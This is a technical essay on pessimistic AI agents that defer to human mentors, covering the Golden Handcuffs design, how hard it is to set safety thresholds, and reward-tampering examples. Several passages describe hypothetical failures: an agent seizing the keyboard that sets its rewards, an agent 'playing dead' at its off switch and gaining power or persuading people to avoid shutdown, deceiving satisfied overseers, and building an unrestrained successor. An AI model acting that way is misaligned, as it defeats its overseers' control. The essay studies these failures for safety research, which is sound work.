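An agent that averages over all its models needs no cutoff, but it may accept a real chance of disaster in exchange for a likely gain. In the first two-model example, the averaging agent chose the novel policy even at a 30% chance of ruin, partly because ruin scored 0, the lowest possible score. Ebtekar and Cohen keep the average but make ruin score far lower in the agent's models. Their Golden Handcuffs agent believes that rewards can fall to −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never receives this penalty.

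Once such an agent has learned to expect rewards near the top of the range, it has little to gain from a change and a lot to lose. The designer could get the same effect by compressing the real rewards into a narrow band at the top of the 0-to-1 range. An L of 999 corresponds to real rewards between 0.999 and 1.

### An average that includes ruin

At each step, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, averaged over all its models. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. A mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from what mentors do, and this happens less often over time. At all other times the agent follows its best plan, which Ebtekar and Cohen call the optimising policy. The agent has no models of its mentors and doesn't try to predict what they could achieve.

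Suppose the agent assigns probability p to a reward of −L at every step from now on, whatever it does. In all other cases its value is at most 1, so the value of its best plan is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

This is −1 or lower if p is at least 2/(L + 1). A 0.2% chance of permanent ruin is therefore enough to bring in a mentor when L = 999, as is a chance of two in a billion when L is a billion.

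The five-model example shows how L can replace the threshold β. Suppose each value of 0 in that example stands for ruin, which this agent scores as −L. The novel plan then leads to ruin with probability 8%, and the familiar plan with probability 3%.

| L | Familiar plan, average | Novel plan, average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | Novel plan |
| 10 | 0.28 | −0.03 | Familiar plan |
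| 50 | −0.92 | −3.23 | Familiar plan |
| 100 | −2.42 | −7.23 | Ask the mentor |

The agent switches to the familiar plan when L passes about 4 and to the mentor at about 52.5. As β increased, the original agent went through the same three decisions.

But the two agents treat unlikely models differently. The averaging agent adds up the weight of every model that predicts ruin, so ranking and ties do not matter. In the earlier case of 1,000 equally likely models, it would count the full 10% chance of disaster that a small plausible set might miss. A mildly disappointing outcome in an unlikely model has almost no effect on the average, but it can determine the value the pessimistic agent gives a plan.

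Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant in which the agent yields whenever a permanent "hell" state has a substantial probability of arising soon, which makes the design an explicit cutoff on probability. The quantity 2/(L + 1) has the same role as 1 − β, but it applies to the total probability of ruin rather than the weight of any one model.

### How new is this moment?

Even after years of good rewards, some models still predict ruin from a particular moment on. They survive for the same reason as the zero-reward variants in Cohen and Hutter's design. Under a prior that favours short programs, the weight of such a model depends on how briefly a program can specify that moment.

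Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced a measure of this, called stopping complexity. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain it in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs about log N bits, so it gets longer as the exit gets farther away, but "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short even if the bridge is very far away. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver would see the bridge only after passing the exit.

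The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's life is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it arrives and halts exactly then. For an event E, let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell from any history whether E has just happened. A program that halts the first time E happens needs only a few bits more than K(E). A program that halts at the hundredth occurrence needs about 12 further bits to specify the number. The first occurrence of a simple event therefore has a low stopping complexity, however late it comes, and the complexity rises gradually as the event repeats.

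### Why the true environment drops out

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C, the same for all events and histories, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor does. The proof has four steps:

1. The agent's prior corresponds to running a universal computer on random bits. A particular program of k bits then has probability 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Any program for a world can be joined to any program that halts at the present moment. The combination behaves like the original world until the second program halts, and then gives a reward of −L forever. It may be called a penalty variant of that world. The instruction that joins the two programs has a fixed length, which contributes to C.
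3. Every world that fits the history has penalty variants of this kind, with weight in the same proportion to its own. All the penalty variants together therefore hold at least that proportion of the total weight. If E has just happened for the first time, the proportion is at least 2^−K(E), up to a constant factor.
4. If L is large enough, this much weight on ruin pushes the agent's value down to −1, and a mentor takes over. The same holds for the value of an action that would cause E. When the optimising policy acts, its best action is worth more than −1, so that action cannot be one that causes E for the first time.

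Because of the third step, the condition on L does not involve w(μ), the prior weight of the true environment. Cohen and Hutter's proof requires the variant of the true environment to have enough weight on its own. In an average, the variants of false environments count just as much as that one.

For example, suppose 1,000 worlds hold about 0.1% of the weight each, and each has a penalty variant with 2⁻¹⁰ of its weight. Each variant then holds about a millionth of the total weight. A top-β agent would need a β of about 0.999999 to be certain of including a given variant. All the variants together hold about 0.1%, so an L of about 2,000 is enough for the averaging agent.

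The earlier theorem about unprecedented events can fail if the true environment loses most of its weight by chance. With the imagined penalty, the agent avoids E on every possible history, because the proof does not depend on the true environment. One value of L also covers all events up to a given complexity, without having to add up a failure probability for each event.

A larger L extends the protection to repetitions. The optimising policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + C), with the logarithm in base 2. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the optimising policy cannot cause E until it has happened 36 times, so the protection can survive some mistakes by mentors.

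The same formula gives how long a mentor stays in charge after something new happens. For example, the event "E has happened at some point" is true at every step from the first E onward and takes only a few more bits to describe than E. If L is a thousand times the minimum for this event, mentors choose every action for at least the first 36 of those steps. If L is at the minimum, the proof guarantees only one step. Ebtekar and Cohen expect mentors to use the handover to take precautions, up to and including shutting the agent down.

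A large penalty can also outweigh discounting. In the reservoir example, opening the gate causes a flood 360 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the steps from the flood onward carry only 2.7% of the total weight, so a top-β agent could still give the plan a pessimistic value of 0.97. Multiplying L by 37 makes up for the delay, so if the Golden Handcuffs agent is nearly certain that opening the gate leads to the flood, opening it is worth −1 or less at noon. Multiplying L by 37 is the same as allowing for five or six more bits in K(E). With γ = 0.9, making up for the delay would take about 55 more bits.

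### What it costs in mentor time

The agent yields for safety only when its models give ruin enough weight, and good rewards keep reducing that weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over the agent's whole life

expected number of safety deferrals ≤ (L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1 / w(μ))

The result assumes that the true environment is among the models and never gives a negative reward. For the agent's value to fall to −1, the discounted probability of a negative reward must be at least 1/L. The expected sum of these probabilities over all steps is at most ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ). Each deferral adds at least 1/L to that sum, which gives the bound. The result depends on discounting because the agent's confidence about the distant future can grow extremely slowly.

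Suppose K(E) + C is 30, γ is 0.99 and w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Then L must be at least 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and ln(1/w(μ)) is about 693. Multiplying the three gives a bound of about 7 × 10¹³ deferrals. At one action a minute, that many steps would take about 140 million years.

Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles both L and the bound:

| K(E) + C | Smallest L | Bound on safety deferrals |
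|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

The actual number of deferrals may be far smaller. Along any one history, the probabilities that a random program halts at each moment add up to less than 1. So with L at 2³⁰, the kind of novelty used in the safety proof can force at most about 540 million deferrals. Any others must come from other uncertainty about future rewards.

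The early steps give a rough lower estimate, because their step numbers have short descriptions. The agent must defer for about the first 6,500 steps if C accounts for 10 of the 30 bits, and for about the first 2.4 million if C is close to 0. Both figures ignore some further constants. The theory gives a designer little idea of where the number of deferrals will fall between a few thousand and 7 × 10¹³.

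The random handovers add to this. At step t, a handover begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The expected number of handover steps in the first T steps is at most of order T^(2/3) log T, so their share of the total tends to zero. With γ = 0.99, the decline is slow. Around the millionth step, a handover begins about once in every hundred steps the agent controls and lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in charge about 70% of the time, even without safety deferrals. By the trillionth step, this falls to about 4%.

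In return, the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. Cohen and Hutter had only a guarantee for the distant future, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate. Their theorem limits the sum, over the first T steps, of the squared gap between the best mentor's value and the agent's. The limit's main terms grow in proportion to L² × T^(2/3). Values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed T, and a limit above T adds no information. With a single mentor and the numbers above, the limit drops below T only after about 3 × 10⁶⁴ steps. Each extra bit in K(E) multiplies that time by 64.

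The rate is therefore useful for showing how performance depends on L, but not for predicting how well an agent with a large L will perform, because the agent might catch up with its mentor far sooner than the proof shows.

### Is L easier to choose than β?

Underestimating the complexity of the true environment affects the two designs very differently. Suppose again that the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and that E's zero-reward variant has a relative weight of 2⁻³⁰. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³¹². If the environment actually takes 1,010 bits to describe rather than 1,000, their bound rises from 1% to more than 1,000%, so it no longer guarantees anything. In the newer design, the same mistake leaves the safety condition unchanged and raises the bound on deferrals by 1%.

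A mistake about the event is just as serious in both approaches. If E takes ten more bits than the designer allowed for, L is about a thousand times too small and the guarantee no longer applies.

K(E) is also hard to know. The length of any working program that recognises E gives an upper limit on K(E), but a designer who can write such a program could forbid E directly. For dangers nobody has thought of, the designer can only choose a number of bits and hope that every serious danger has a shorter description. C is also unknown because it depends on the language in which the agent's programs are written. Ebtekar and Cohen show only that C exists.

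Choosing a huge L to be safe raises the bounds on both deferrals and lost performance. Still, L is the better parameter in one important respect, because a designer can set it without guessing how complex the whole world is.

### A learned predictor in place of the ideal one

In October 2026, Suwandi examined how a deferral rule like the Golden Handcuffs agent's behaves when a trained predictor replaces the ideal average over all programs. The analysis uses a simplified setting with fixed-length episodes.

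Let b be the largest error in the probability that the learned predictor gives to any set of futures, under any plan the agent considers. Returns range from −L to 1, so an error of b in probability can become an error of (L + 1)b in value. The learned agent and the ideal one are sure to make the same decision about deferring only if the ideal value differs from the trigger by more than (L + 1)b plus an allowance for imperfect planning. If L is 2³⁰, b must be less than about one in a billion to keep the error in value below 1.

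The designer can ensure that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would by raising the trigger by (L + 1)b. If b is one in a million, the increase is more than 1,000. No plan can be worth more than 1, so the agent would always defer. Suwandi adds that this does not prove a larger L makes a real agent less safe, since L also changes the values of plans and may change which one the agent chooses.

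Low average error in training is weak evidence of accuracy in rare situations. In one of Suwandi's examples, the learned predictor matches the ideal one except after a rare observation, when it assigns 50% probability to an outcome to which the ideal predictor assigns 100%. As the observation becomes rarer, the average error approaches zero, but the error after that observation stays the same. This is a serious problem for Golden Handcuffs, because the safety trigger matters most in situations that training seldom or never included.

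Even perfect agreement about when to defer would not be enough. Suwandi describes two equally likely worlds, one in which only the first of two actions succeeds and one in which only the second does. The ideal agent is indifferent and breaks the tie by taking the first. An agent whose learned predictor slightly overrates the second action takes the second. Neither agent defers, but in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails. Suwandi notes that this is consistent with the theorem about the ideal agent, but it shows that an approximate version would also need some guarantee about the actions taken between deferrals.

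### Useful novelty and other limits

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run their agent. Limiting protection to events that a program can recognise quickly, as Cohen and Hutter do, would help, but the agent would still be very slow. They see some hope in evidence that neural networks approximate the ideal predictor, because designers might then be able to adapt existing training methods.

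The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. Suppose E is an achievement that is simple to describe but beyond every mentor. No mentor will be the first to bring it about, so with a large enough L the agent never will either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists pessimism among several remedies that "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability", and infers that international coordination will be needed to prevent a race to the bottom. The 2020 paper expressed more hope that a pessimistic agent could significantly outperform some mentors. The two views are compatible, since an agent can outperform its mentor and still be less capable than it would be without pessimism.

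Another weakness is that the agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so its plans ignore what a mentor would do. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an agent built to ignore its own off switch when planning. Such an agent has no reason to protect the switch. But if it learns that its operators would scrap it if the switch failed, it may "play dead" when they press the switch. Playing dead could reduce its rewards, so it may try to avoid that by persuading people or gaining power. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the trigger is inside the agent and a mentor can take over when something unexpected goes wrong. The mentor's intervention would not help if the agent had already built a successor without the same restraint.

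They leave open whether any value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance on real tasks. They think settling this will require both experiments and theory that can predict whether a good result would carry over to new situations.

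## Why does no argument fix the right threshold?

A designer might hope to calculate the threshold β from the safety theorem, which limits the chance that the agent is the first to cause an event E to (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)). If δ is the largest chance of failure the designer will accept, setting the bound equal to δ and solving for β gives

β = 1 − δ × c_E × w(μ)

The formula proves that a suitable threshold exists for every event within the computational limits and every δ above zero. To calculate that threshold, the designer needs the prior weight of the true environment, the relative weight of the harm and a value for δ.

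### Inputs nobody has

The designer has to guess w(μ), the prior weight of the true environment, because looking it up would require identifying that environment, and a designer who could do that would have little need for an agent that learns. A guess that is too high can void the guarantee, and one that is too low adds mentor queries. Under a prior that favours short programs, the designer could prove a lower bound on w(μ) by writing a program that behaves exactly like the world, but nobody can do that for the real world.

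The relative weight c_E is no easier to find. It is the prior weight of the zero-reward variant divided by w(μ), so multiplying it by w(μ) gives the variant's prior weight. To use the formula, the designer therefore needs to know the weight of one model, which contains a complete description of the world and an exact test for the harm. The pessimistic agent is attractive because its designer needs neither the description nor the test.

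Choosing δ is a value judgement. Engineers make similar judgements about dams and aircraft, but they know what kind of failure they are judging. A 1% chance may be acceptable if E is a broken vase and unacceptable if E is the death of everyone. The number of agents also matters. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of causing the harm, it should expect about ten failures.

Both weights also depend on the language used to write the agent's models. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if an interpreter comes first, so a model's shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. But even with a 100-bit interpreter, a model's weight can differ between the languages by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

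Suppose that the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language and the variant takes 1,030, while in another language they take 950 and 1,010. The required 1 − β is then about a million times larger in the second language, although the world, the event and δ are the same. Cohen and colleagues note that there are "no clear desiderata when choosing a language".

### Splitting a model into copies

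The effect of a threshold also depends on how the designer counts hypotheses. In the five-model example, model 1 has a weight of 0.50. Suppose the designer replaces it with 20 identical copies, each with a weight of 0.025. The total weight on each prediction stays the same.

The other four models now outrank every copy, so they enter the plausible set first. At β = 0.75, the set contains all four and 11 of the copies. Both plans are worth 0 under model 5, so the agent asks its mentor. Before the split, it would have taken the novel plan.

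| Threshold β | Decision with one model 1 | Decision with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Novel plan | Novel plan |
| 0.42 to just under 0.47 | Novel plan | Familiar plan |
| 0.47 to just under 0.92 | Novel plan | Ask the mentor |
| 0.92 to just under 0.97 | Familiar plan | Ask the mentor |
| 0.97 or higher | Ask the mentor | Ask the mentor |

Splitting can also make an agent less cautious. For example, an agent might have three models with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, of which only the second predicts that a plan ends in disaster. With β = 0.65, the plausible set contains the first two, so the agent takes the disaster into account. If the designer splits the second model into 30 copies with a weight of 0.01 each, the set contains only the other two models, and the agent ignores the disaster even though it still gives it a 30% chance.

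The relative cutoff has the same weakness. With α = 0.05, it keeps models 1 to 4 in the original five-model example. After model 1 is split into 20 copies, it keeps models 2 to 5 and drops every copy of model 1, even though the copies together hold half the total weight. An agent that averages over its models is unaffected, since 20 copies with weight 0.025 each contribute as much to the average as one model with weight 0.50.

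Copies arise easily in practice because many programs compute the same world-model. A programmer can always add instructions that do nothing. Cohen and Hutter's class contains each distinct world-model only once, but a real agent would have to work with programs. Copies can occur even in the exploding bandit from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. If two features are on for exactly the same levers, two lists that differ only in which of these features they count predict the same rewards.

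The paper's theorem for the relative cutoff allows duplicate models, but its condition uses the weight of a single copy. If the true model's weight is split equally among 20 copies, the theorem requires an α 20 times smaller.

Merging equivalent models and adding up their weights works well in a small class. For the bandit, a computer can compare what all 1,024 lists predict for the ten levers. But no general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output. Running both may reveal a difference, but it can't rule one out, because the first difference might come at any later step. Limiting each program's running time per step doesn't solve this.

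Merging identical models would also leave near-copies, such as 20 models whose predictions differ by one part in a billion. To merge those, the designer has to decide how similar two models must be, which adds another parameter.

Merging models just because they agree on everything so far would be dangerous. The true environment and its zero-reward variant agree in this way until E happens, and merging them would remove the model that makes the agent avoid E.

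### Weighing harm against queries

A designer could instead look for the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The sources on pessimistic agents give no such rule, but a simple one follows from a few assumptions. Suppose that causing E costs H, that each query costs q, and that the number of queries is k / (1 − β) for some constant k. The forced queries calculated earlier grow at roughly this rate. If the designer also treats the safety bound as the actual chance of failure, the expected cost is

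H × (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)) + q × k / (1 − β)

Raising β reduces the cost of harm and increases the cost of queries. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

1 − β = √( q × k × c_E × w(μ) / H )

For example, suppose a query costs $1, the harm costs $1 trillion, and c_E × w(μ) is 2⁻³⁰. The earlier figures for forced queries suggest that k is very roughly 0.001. The best 1 − β is then about 10⁻¹². At that threshold, the agent makes about a billion queries and the bound on the chance of failure is 0.1%, so the cost of queries and the bound on the expected cost of harm are each about $1 billion.

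The designer still needs to know c_E and w(μ) to use the formula. The square root reduces the effect of an error in them, but not enough. If the harm takes ten more bits to describe than the designer thought, the best 1 − β is 32 times smaller, rather than 1,024 times. But if the designer kept the value of 1 − β chosen above, the bound on the chance of failure would rise from 0.1% to just over 100%.

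The rule gives no useful guarantee for a more realistic world. With a 1,000-bit environment and a harm that takes 30 more bits, it sets 1 − β to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶³. The bound on the chance of failure is then about 3 × 10¹⁴⁷, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

The designer could correct for this by counting any bound above 1 as 1. A designer following the rule would then pay for a guarantee only if the harm would cost more than about 10³⁰⁷ dollars. If the harm would cost less, the designer would treat it as certain and save money on queries.

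This advice is absurd because the bound is not an estimate of the risk. Neither is the relative cutoff's guarantee in the exploding bandit. With α at 0.1, it guarantees only that the guardrail's estimate of harm will be high enough with a frequency of at least −101, which is uninformative because every frequency is at least 0.

The formula also leaves out what the agent loses by avoiding unfamiliar actions that would have helped. If a dam is cracking, opening an unfamiliar gate might save the town below or flood it. A higher threshold could make the agent leave the gate shut in both cases. Whether that is better depends on facts about the dam that the formula doesn't include.

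### When the truth is not among the models

If the agent's model class does not contain the true environment, w(μ) is 0, and no threshold below 1 gives a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues expect this to be common, writing that a computational model of a human demonstrator will always differ from the demonstrator.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes how, for independent observations, the posterior weight instead gathers on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy. Relative entropy is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability.

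The closest model by this measure may fail to predict a danger. Suppose a lever really pays out 90% of the time, while model A predicts 89% and model B predicts 85%. Only model B correctly predicts that a second, untried lever is a trap. Pulls of the first lever slightly favour A on average, so the ratio of B's weight to A's typically falls by a factor of about 32,000 after 1,000 pulls and about 10⁴⁵ after 10,000.

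A fixed threshold that includes B at the start will therefore exclude it later. If B were the true environment, Doob's inequality would make it very unlikely for B's weight to fall that far, but it gives no such guarantee for a model that is right only about the trap.

Some protection against unprecedented events could remain, because models other than the true one also have zero-reward variants. Model A can have one for pulling the second lever, and the variant's weight stays in a fixed ratio to A's until someone pulls that lever. If A keeps most of the weight, a high enough threshold keeps the variant in the plausible set. The agent then avoids the trap, even though A itself predicts no danger there.

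This argument requires one model, or a few, to keep enough weight for the agent's whole lifetime. If the class doesn't contain the true model, the weight might keep moving from one model to another as each makes mistakes. No theorem about the pessimistic agent covers this case. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid part of the problem by averaging, which counts the variants of many different models together.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an imitator might still be safe if the best available model of the mentor gives bad events a low probability, but they leave the proof to others. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes using partial theories, which resemble the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. The agent could then do without a single model that describes the whole world.

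Infra-Bayesianism is another approach, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor. The Alignment Newsletter connects it with the problem of agents that are part of their own world. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case among the possibilities left open. The designer still has to decide which hypotheses to include.

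### Letting the mentor go first

The most practical way to deal with w(μ) is to start with the mentor-led steps that Cohen and Hutter suggest and set β only after that.

As with the imitator, the time this takes depends on how the false models differ from the true one. With about a million equally likely models, the true one reaches a weight of one half after 20 steps if each step rules out half of the remaining false models, but after about a million steps if each step rules out one.

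When outcomes are random, the odds against a rival model change more gradually. If observations are independent, each one raises the log odds by, on average, the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the rival's. If a lever pays 90% of the time and the rival predicts 30%, about 17 pulls multiply the odds by a million. If the rival predicts 89%, it takes about 26,000 pulls.

Rivals that differ from the truth only about actions the mentor avoids never lose weight, however long the demonstration lasts.

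After the mentor-led period, the designer can see every model's weight but still doesn't know which model is true. If the designer is willing to adopt the agent's posterior as their own belief, they can average the safety bound over all the models that might be true. Suppose that n models hold 99% of the weight, and that whichever model is true, E has a relative weight of at least c. This gives

average chance of failure ≤ n × (1 − β) / c + 1%

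The true model's weight cancels out of the formula. A model with weight w is true with probability w, and the safety bound if it is true is (1 − β) / (c × w), so each of the n models contributes (1 − β) / c. If the truth is one of the remaining models, the designer counts failure as certain.

With 100 models and c = 2⁻¹⁰, setting 1 − β to about 10⁻⁷ keeps the average chance of failure to about 2%. The agent can in principle work out n from its posterior, so this is better than guessing w(μ).

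The result is only as reliable as the posterior, which still depends on the choice of language and assumes that the class contains the true environment. The number n may be very large if many rivals differ only about untested actions. The value of c remains unknown because mentor-led steps do not change the ratio between the true environment and its zero-reward variant until E happens.

### Putting a ceiling on the complexity of harm

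In a forum post introducing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen argues that a designer who wants the agent to avoid an unprecedented bad outcome needs to know only an upper limit on that outcome's computational complexity. The post's example of such an outcome is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

This kind of complexity measures how much time and memory a program needs to recognise the event. It determines which models must be in the class, but it does not determine β. To set β, the designer needs a limit on the number of bits it takes to describe the event. For example, a program can quickly check whether the latest observation appears in a stored list of a million random numbers, but the program is very long because it contains the list.

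A limit in bits would give the designer a lower limit on c_E, and it seems reasonable to hope that the worst harms have short descriptions. The example above takes only seven words, but that is because English speakers already know what people and death are. The agent's program has to recognise the event from a history of actions, observations and rewards.

A description of the event may be able to reuse parts of the world-model, which already has to describe people if they affect what the agent sees. Suppose that picking out the event still takes 1,000 more bits, the length of about 125 characters of ordinary text. If the true environment has a weight of one half, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires a 1 − β of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴. By the earlier estimate, which ignores constants, the agent would then have to ask its mentor at every step for about 10²⁹⁷ steps.

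If a designer chooses a lower limit to keep queries down, any harm with a longer description falls outside the guarantee.

### Would a moderate threshold prevent reward tampering?

Cohen's post offers a more hopeful argument for lower thresholds. The agent in Oxford that might seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards will avoid doing so if the plausible set includes the benign model, in which reward follows how satisfied the people are, and if some other plan does better in the worst case.

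Cohen's intuition is that this requires a much lower β than a strong guarantee against everyone's death does. The benign model explains the agent's ordinary experience and may have substantial weight, whereas the zero-reward variant may have almost none.

Suppose the keyboard model, in which reward is whatever number is entered, has a weight of 0.70 and the benign model has a weight of 0.25. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1.00 in the keyboard model and 0.10 in the benign one, while honest work is worth 0.70 in both. With β = 0.60, the plausible set contains only the keyboard model and the agent seizes the keyboard. With β = 0.75, both models are in the set and the agent works honestly, so the designer doesn't need a threshold extremely close to 1.

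The argument depends on the weight of the benign model, which could be much lower. Both models may describe the people and the keyboard in detail, but "the number entered" could be far easier to specify than "how satisfied the people are". If the benign model takes 20 more bits to specify, its weight is about a millionth of the keyboard model's, and the designer may need a β above 0.999999 to be sure of including it.

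Human error can further reduce the benign model's weight. If reward always matches satisfaction in that model, a satisfied person who enters a 0 by mistake rules it out permanently. A version with a 1% error rate survives. But if the agent can see the number entered, the keyboard model predicts the reward exactly, so each mistake reduces the benign model's relative weight by a factor of 100, and three mistakes reduce it by a factor of a million.

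*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes the same problem with safety records. If the recording system ever fails, the evidence favours the hypothesis that harm is whatever the system records. A designer can't expect the evidence to favour the intended hypothesis just because people usually keep accurate records.

The benign model also protects only against actions that would displease the people in charge. It may assign a high value to deceiving them if they stay satisfied, or to harm they never notice. A moderate threshold could still prevent obvious tampering with far fewer queries, so Cohen's argument is a good reason to study such thresholds, but it doesn't establish which one a designer should use.

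### Safe enough to be useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that pessimism faces much the same criticism as impact measures, which penalise an AI system for having large effects on the world. Shah found it unclear whether any method that ignores what people value can both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. A pessimistic agent with a β high enough to be trusted might always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. Shah still thought the work valuable, and considered it underrated that preventing existential catastrophe is largely a matter of keeping AI systems from doing drastic things in new situations.

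Shah attributes the worry about usefulness to Cohen, but Cohen's post states it more mildly: it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe, and it might never become much better than a human. Cohen is more confident in the 2023 thesis, writing that the work shows pessimism is a viable path to safe artificial agents. The theorems support this by showing that a safe threshold exists, but they do not show that the agent would be useful at that threshold.

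Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent cannot defer forever, because the query probability falls to zero at every fixed β below 1. But an agent that must keep querying for 10²⁹⁷ steps will defer for as long as anyone uses it. Shah's criticism is therefore strong against a threshold chosen from the safety bound for a complex harm. It is weaker against a moderate threshold, which might prevent many harms the theorem does not cover, though nobody knows how many.

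There is no known principled way to set β, but no one has proved that one cannot exist. The known bounds allow for the worst case, and a sharper analysis might show that much lower thresholds are safe. Ebtekar and Cohen redesigned the agent so that their safety condition no longer depends on the weight of the true environment. A method for setting β would also have to handle copies of models, because changing only the list of models can change the agent's decisions at the same threshold.

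## Do other fields have rules for sizing such a set?

Economists, control engineers and computer scientists also study decision-makers who plan for the worst model in a set. These fields have several ways to choose the set, but each relies on information that the designer of a pessimistic agent may not have.

### Reading the set off a person's choices

The economic theory grew out of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if the chance of red is below 50%, the chance of black is above 50%.

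In *Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler modeled such a person as having a set of probability distributions instead of one. Like the pessimistic agent, the person judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who finds two bets equally good must like a mixture of the two, such as tossing a coin to choose between them, at least as much as either bet. Unless the person is indifferent among all options, the preferences determine the set uniquely.

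An observer can therefore work out the set from a person's choices. Suppose someone finds a $100 bet on red from the second urn exactly as good as a 40% chance of $100, and gives the same answer for black. The probability of red then ranges from 40% to 60% in that person's set. Someone else with the same information might answer 30%, which gives a range of 30% to 70%. Neither is mistaken, because the set describes a person's attitude and the theory does not derive it from evidence.

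If we ignore the mentor, the pessimistic agent's choices at any given moment satisfy the axioms at every threshold β, so the axioms cannot help a designer choose one. The designer could try to find a personal set by comparing gambles, as in the urn example, but would then have to compare gambles on dangers they have never thought of.

### Models that the data cannot tell apart

Robust control is the design of controllers that work well even if the engineer's model is somewhat wrong. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use it to offer "a workable strategy for actually specifying those multiple priors in applied work". Their decision-maker has one baseline model and worries about alternatives that a statistician would struggle to distinguish from it. The procedure has four steps:

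1. The economist picks a value for a parameter that controls how far the alternatives may depart from the baseline, and calculates the worst-case model that results.
2. The economist imagines that either the baseline or the worst-case model produced a data record as long as the real one. A likelihood-ratio test then guesses which, by choosing the model that gives the record the higher probability.
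3. The detection-error probability is how often this test guesses wrong, averaged over the two models. It is 50% if they make identical predictions and approaches 0 as they become easy to tell apart.
4. The economist adjusts the parameter until the detection-error probability reaches a chosen level, commonly around 10% or 20%.

For example, suppose that in the baseline model an economy grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and no link between one year and the next. The alternatives have lower average growth. At a level of 10%, the decision-maker plans for average growth of about 1.5% with 100 years of data, and about 1.0% with 25 years. Raising the level to 20% shrinks the set, so with 100 years of data the decision-maker plans for about 1.7%.

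Anderson and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the detection error. If the alternative shifts average growth by g standard deviations a year and the record covers N years, the bound is

detection error ≤ ½ × exp(−N × g² / 8)

In the 100-year example with a level of 10%, g is about 0.26 and the bound is 22%, roughly twice the true error.

The method was a way to check the theory that fear of a model being wrong could help explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. The detection error indicates whether the amount of fear required is reasonable. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) likewise uses detection errors to identify plausible amounts of robustness. A level of 10% is a convention about reasonable doubt and gives no guarantee against disaster.

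A pessimistic agent in an unrestricted world could not use the method, because no data can distinguish the baseline from its zero-reward variants in advance. The detection error stays at 50% however long the record is. A set of all models with an error above 10% would therefore always include the variant in which reward ends now, so the agent would ask its mentor forever.

This problem arises because the test gives the two models equal prior probability. If it used their actual prior weights, it would always select the heavier model when their predictions are identical, and it would be wrong only when the lighter one is true. For a variant with a relative weight of one in a thousand, the probability of error would be about 0.1%. The designer would then have to decide whether 0.1% is high enough to include the variant, which is the original problem of choosing a cutoff.

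Robust control also has a version without a sharp boundary. The decision-maker considers every model but adds a charge to a model's value that grows with its distance from the baseline, so remote models rarely determine the worst case. If the charge is κ times the relative entropy and the posterior serves as the baseline, a policy's score is

score of π = −κ × ln( sum over all ν of w(ν) × exp(−V(π, ν) / κ) )

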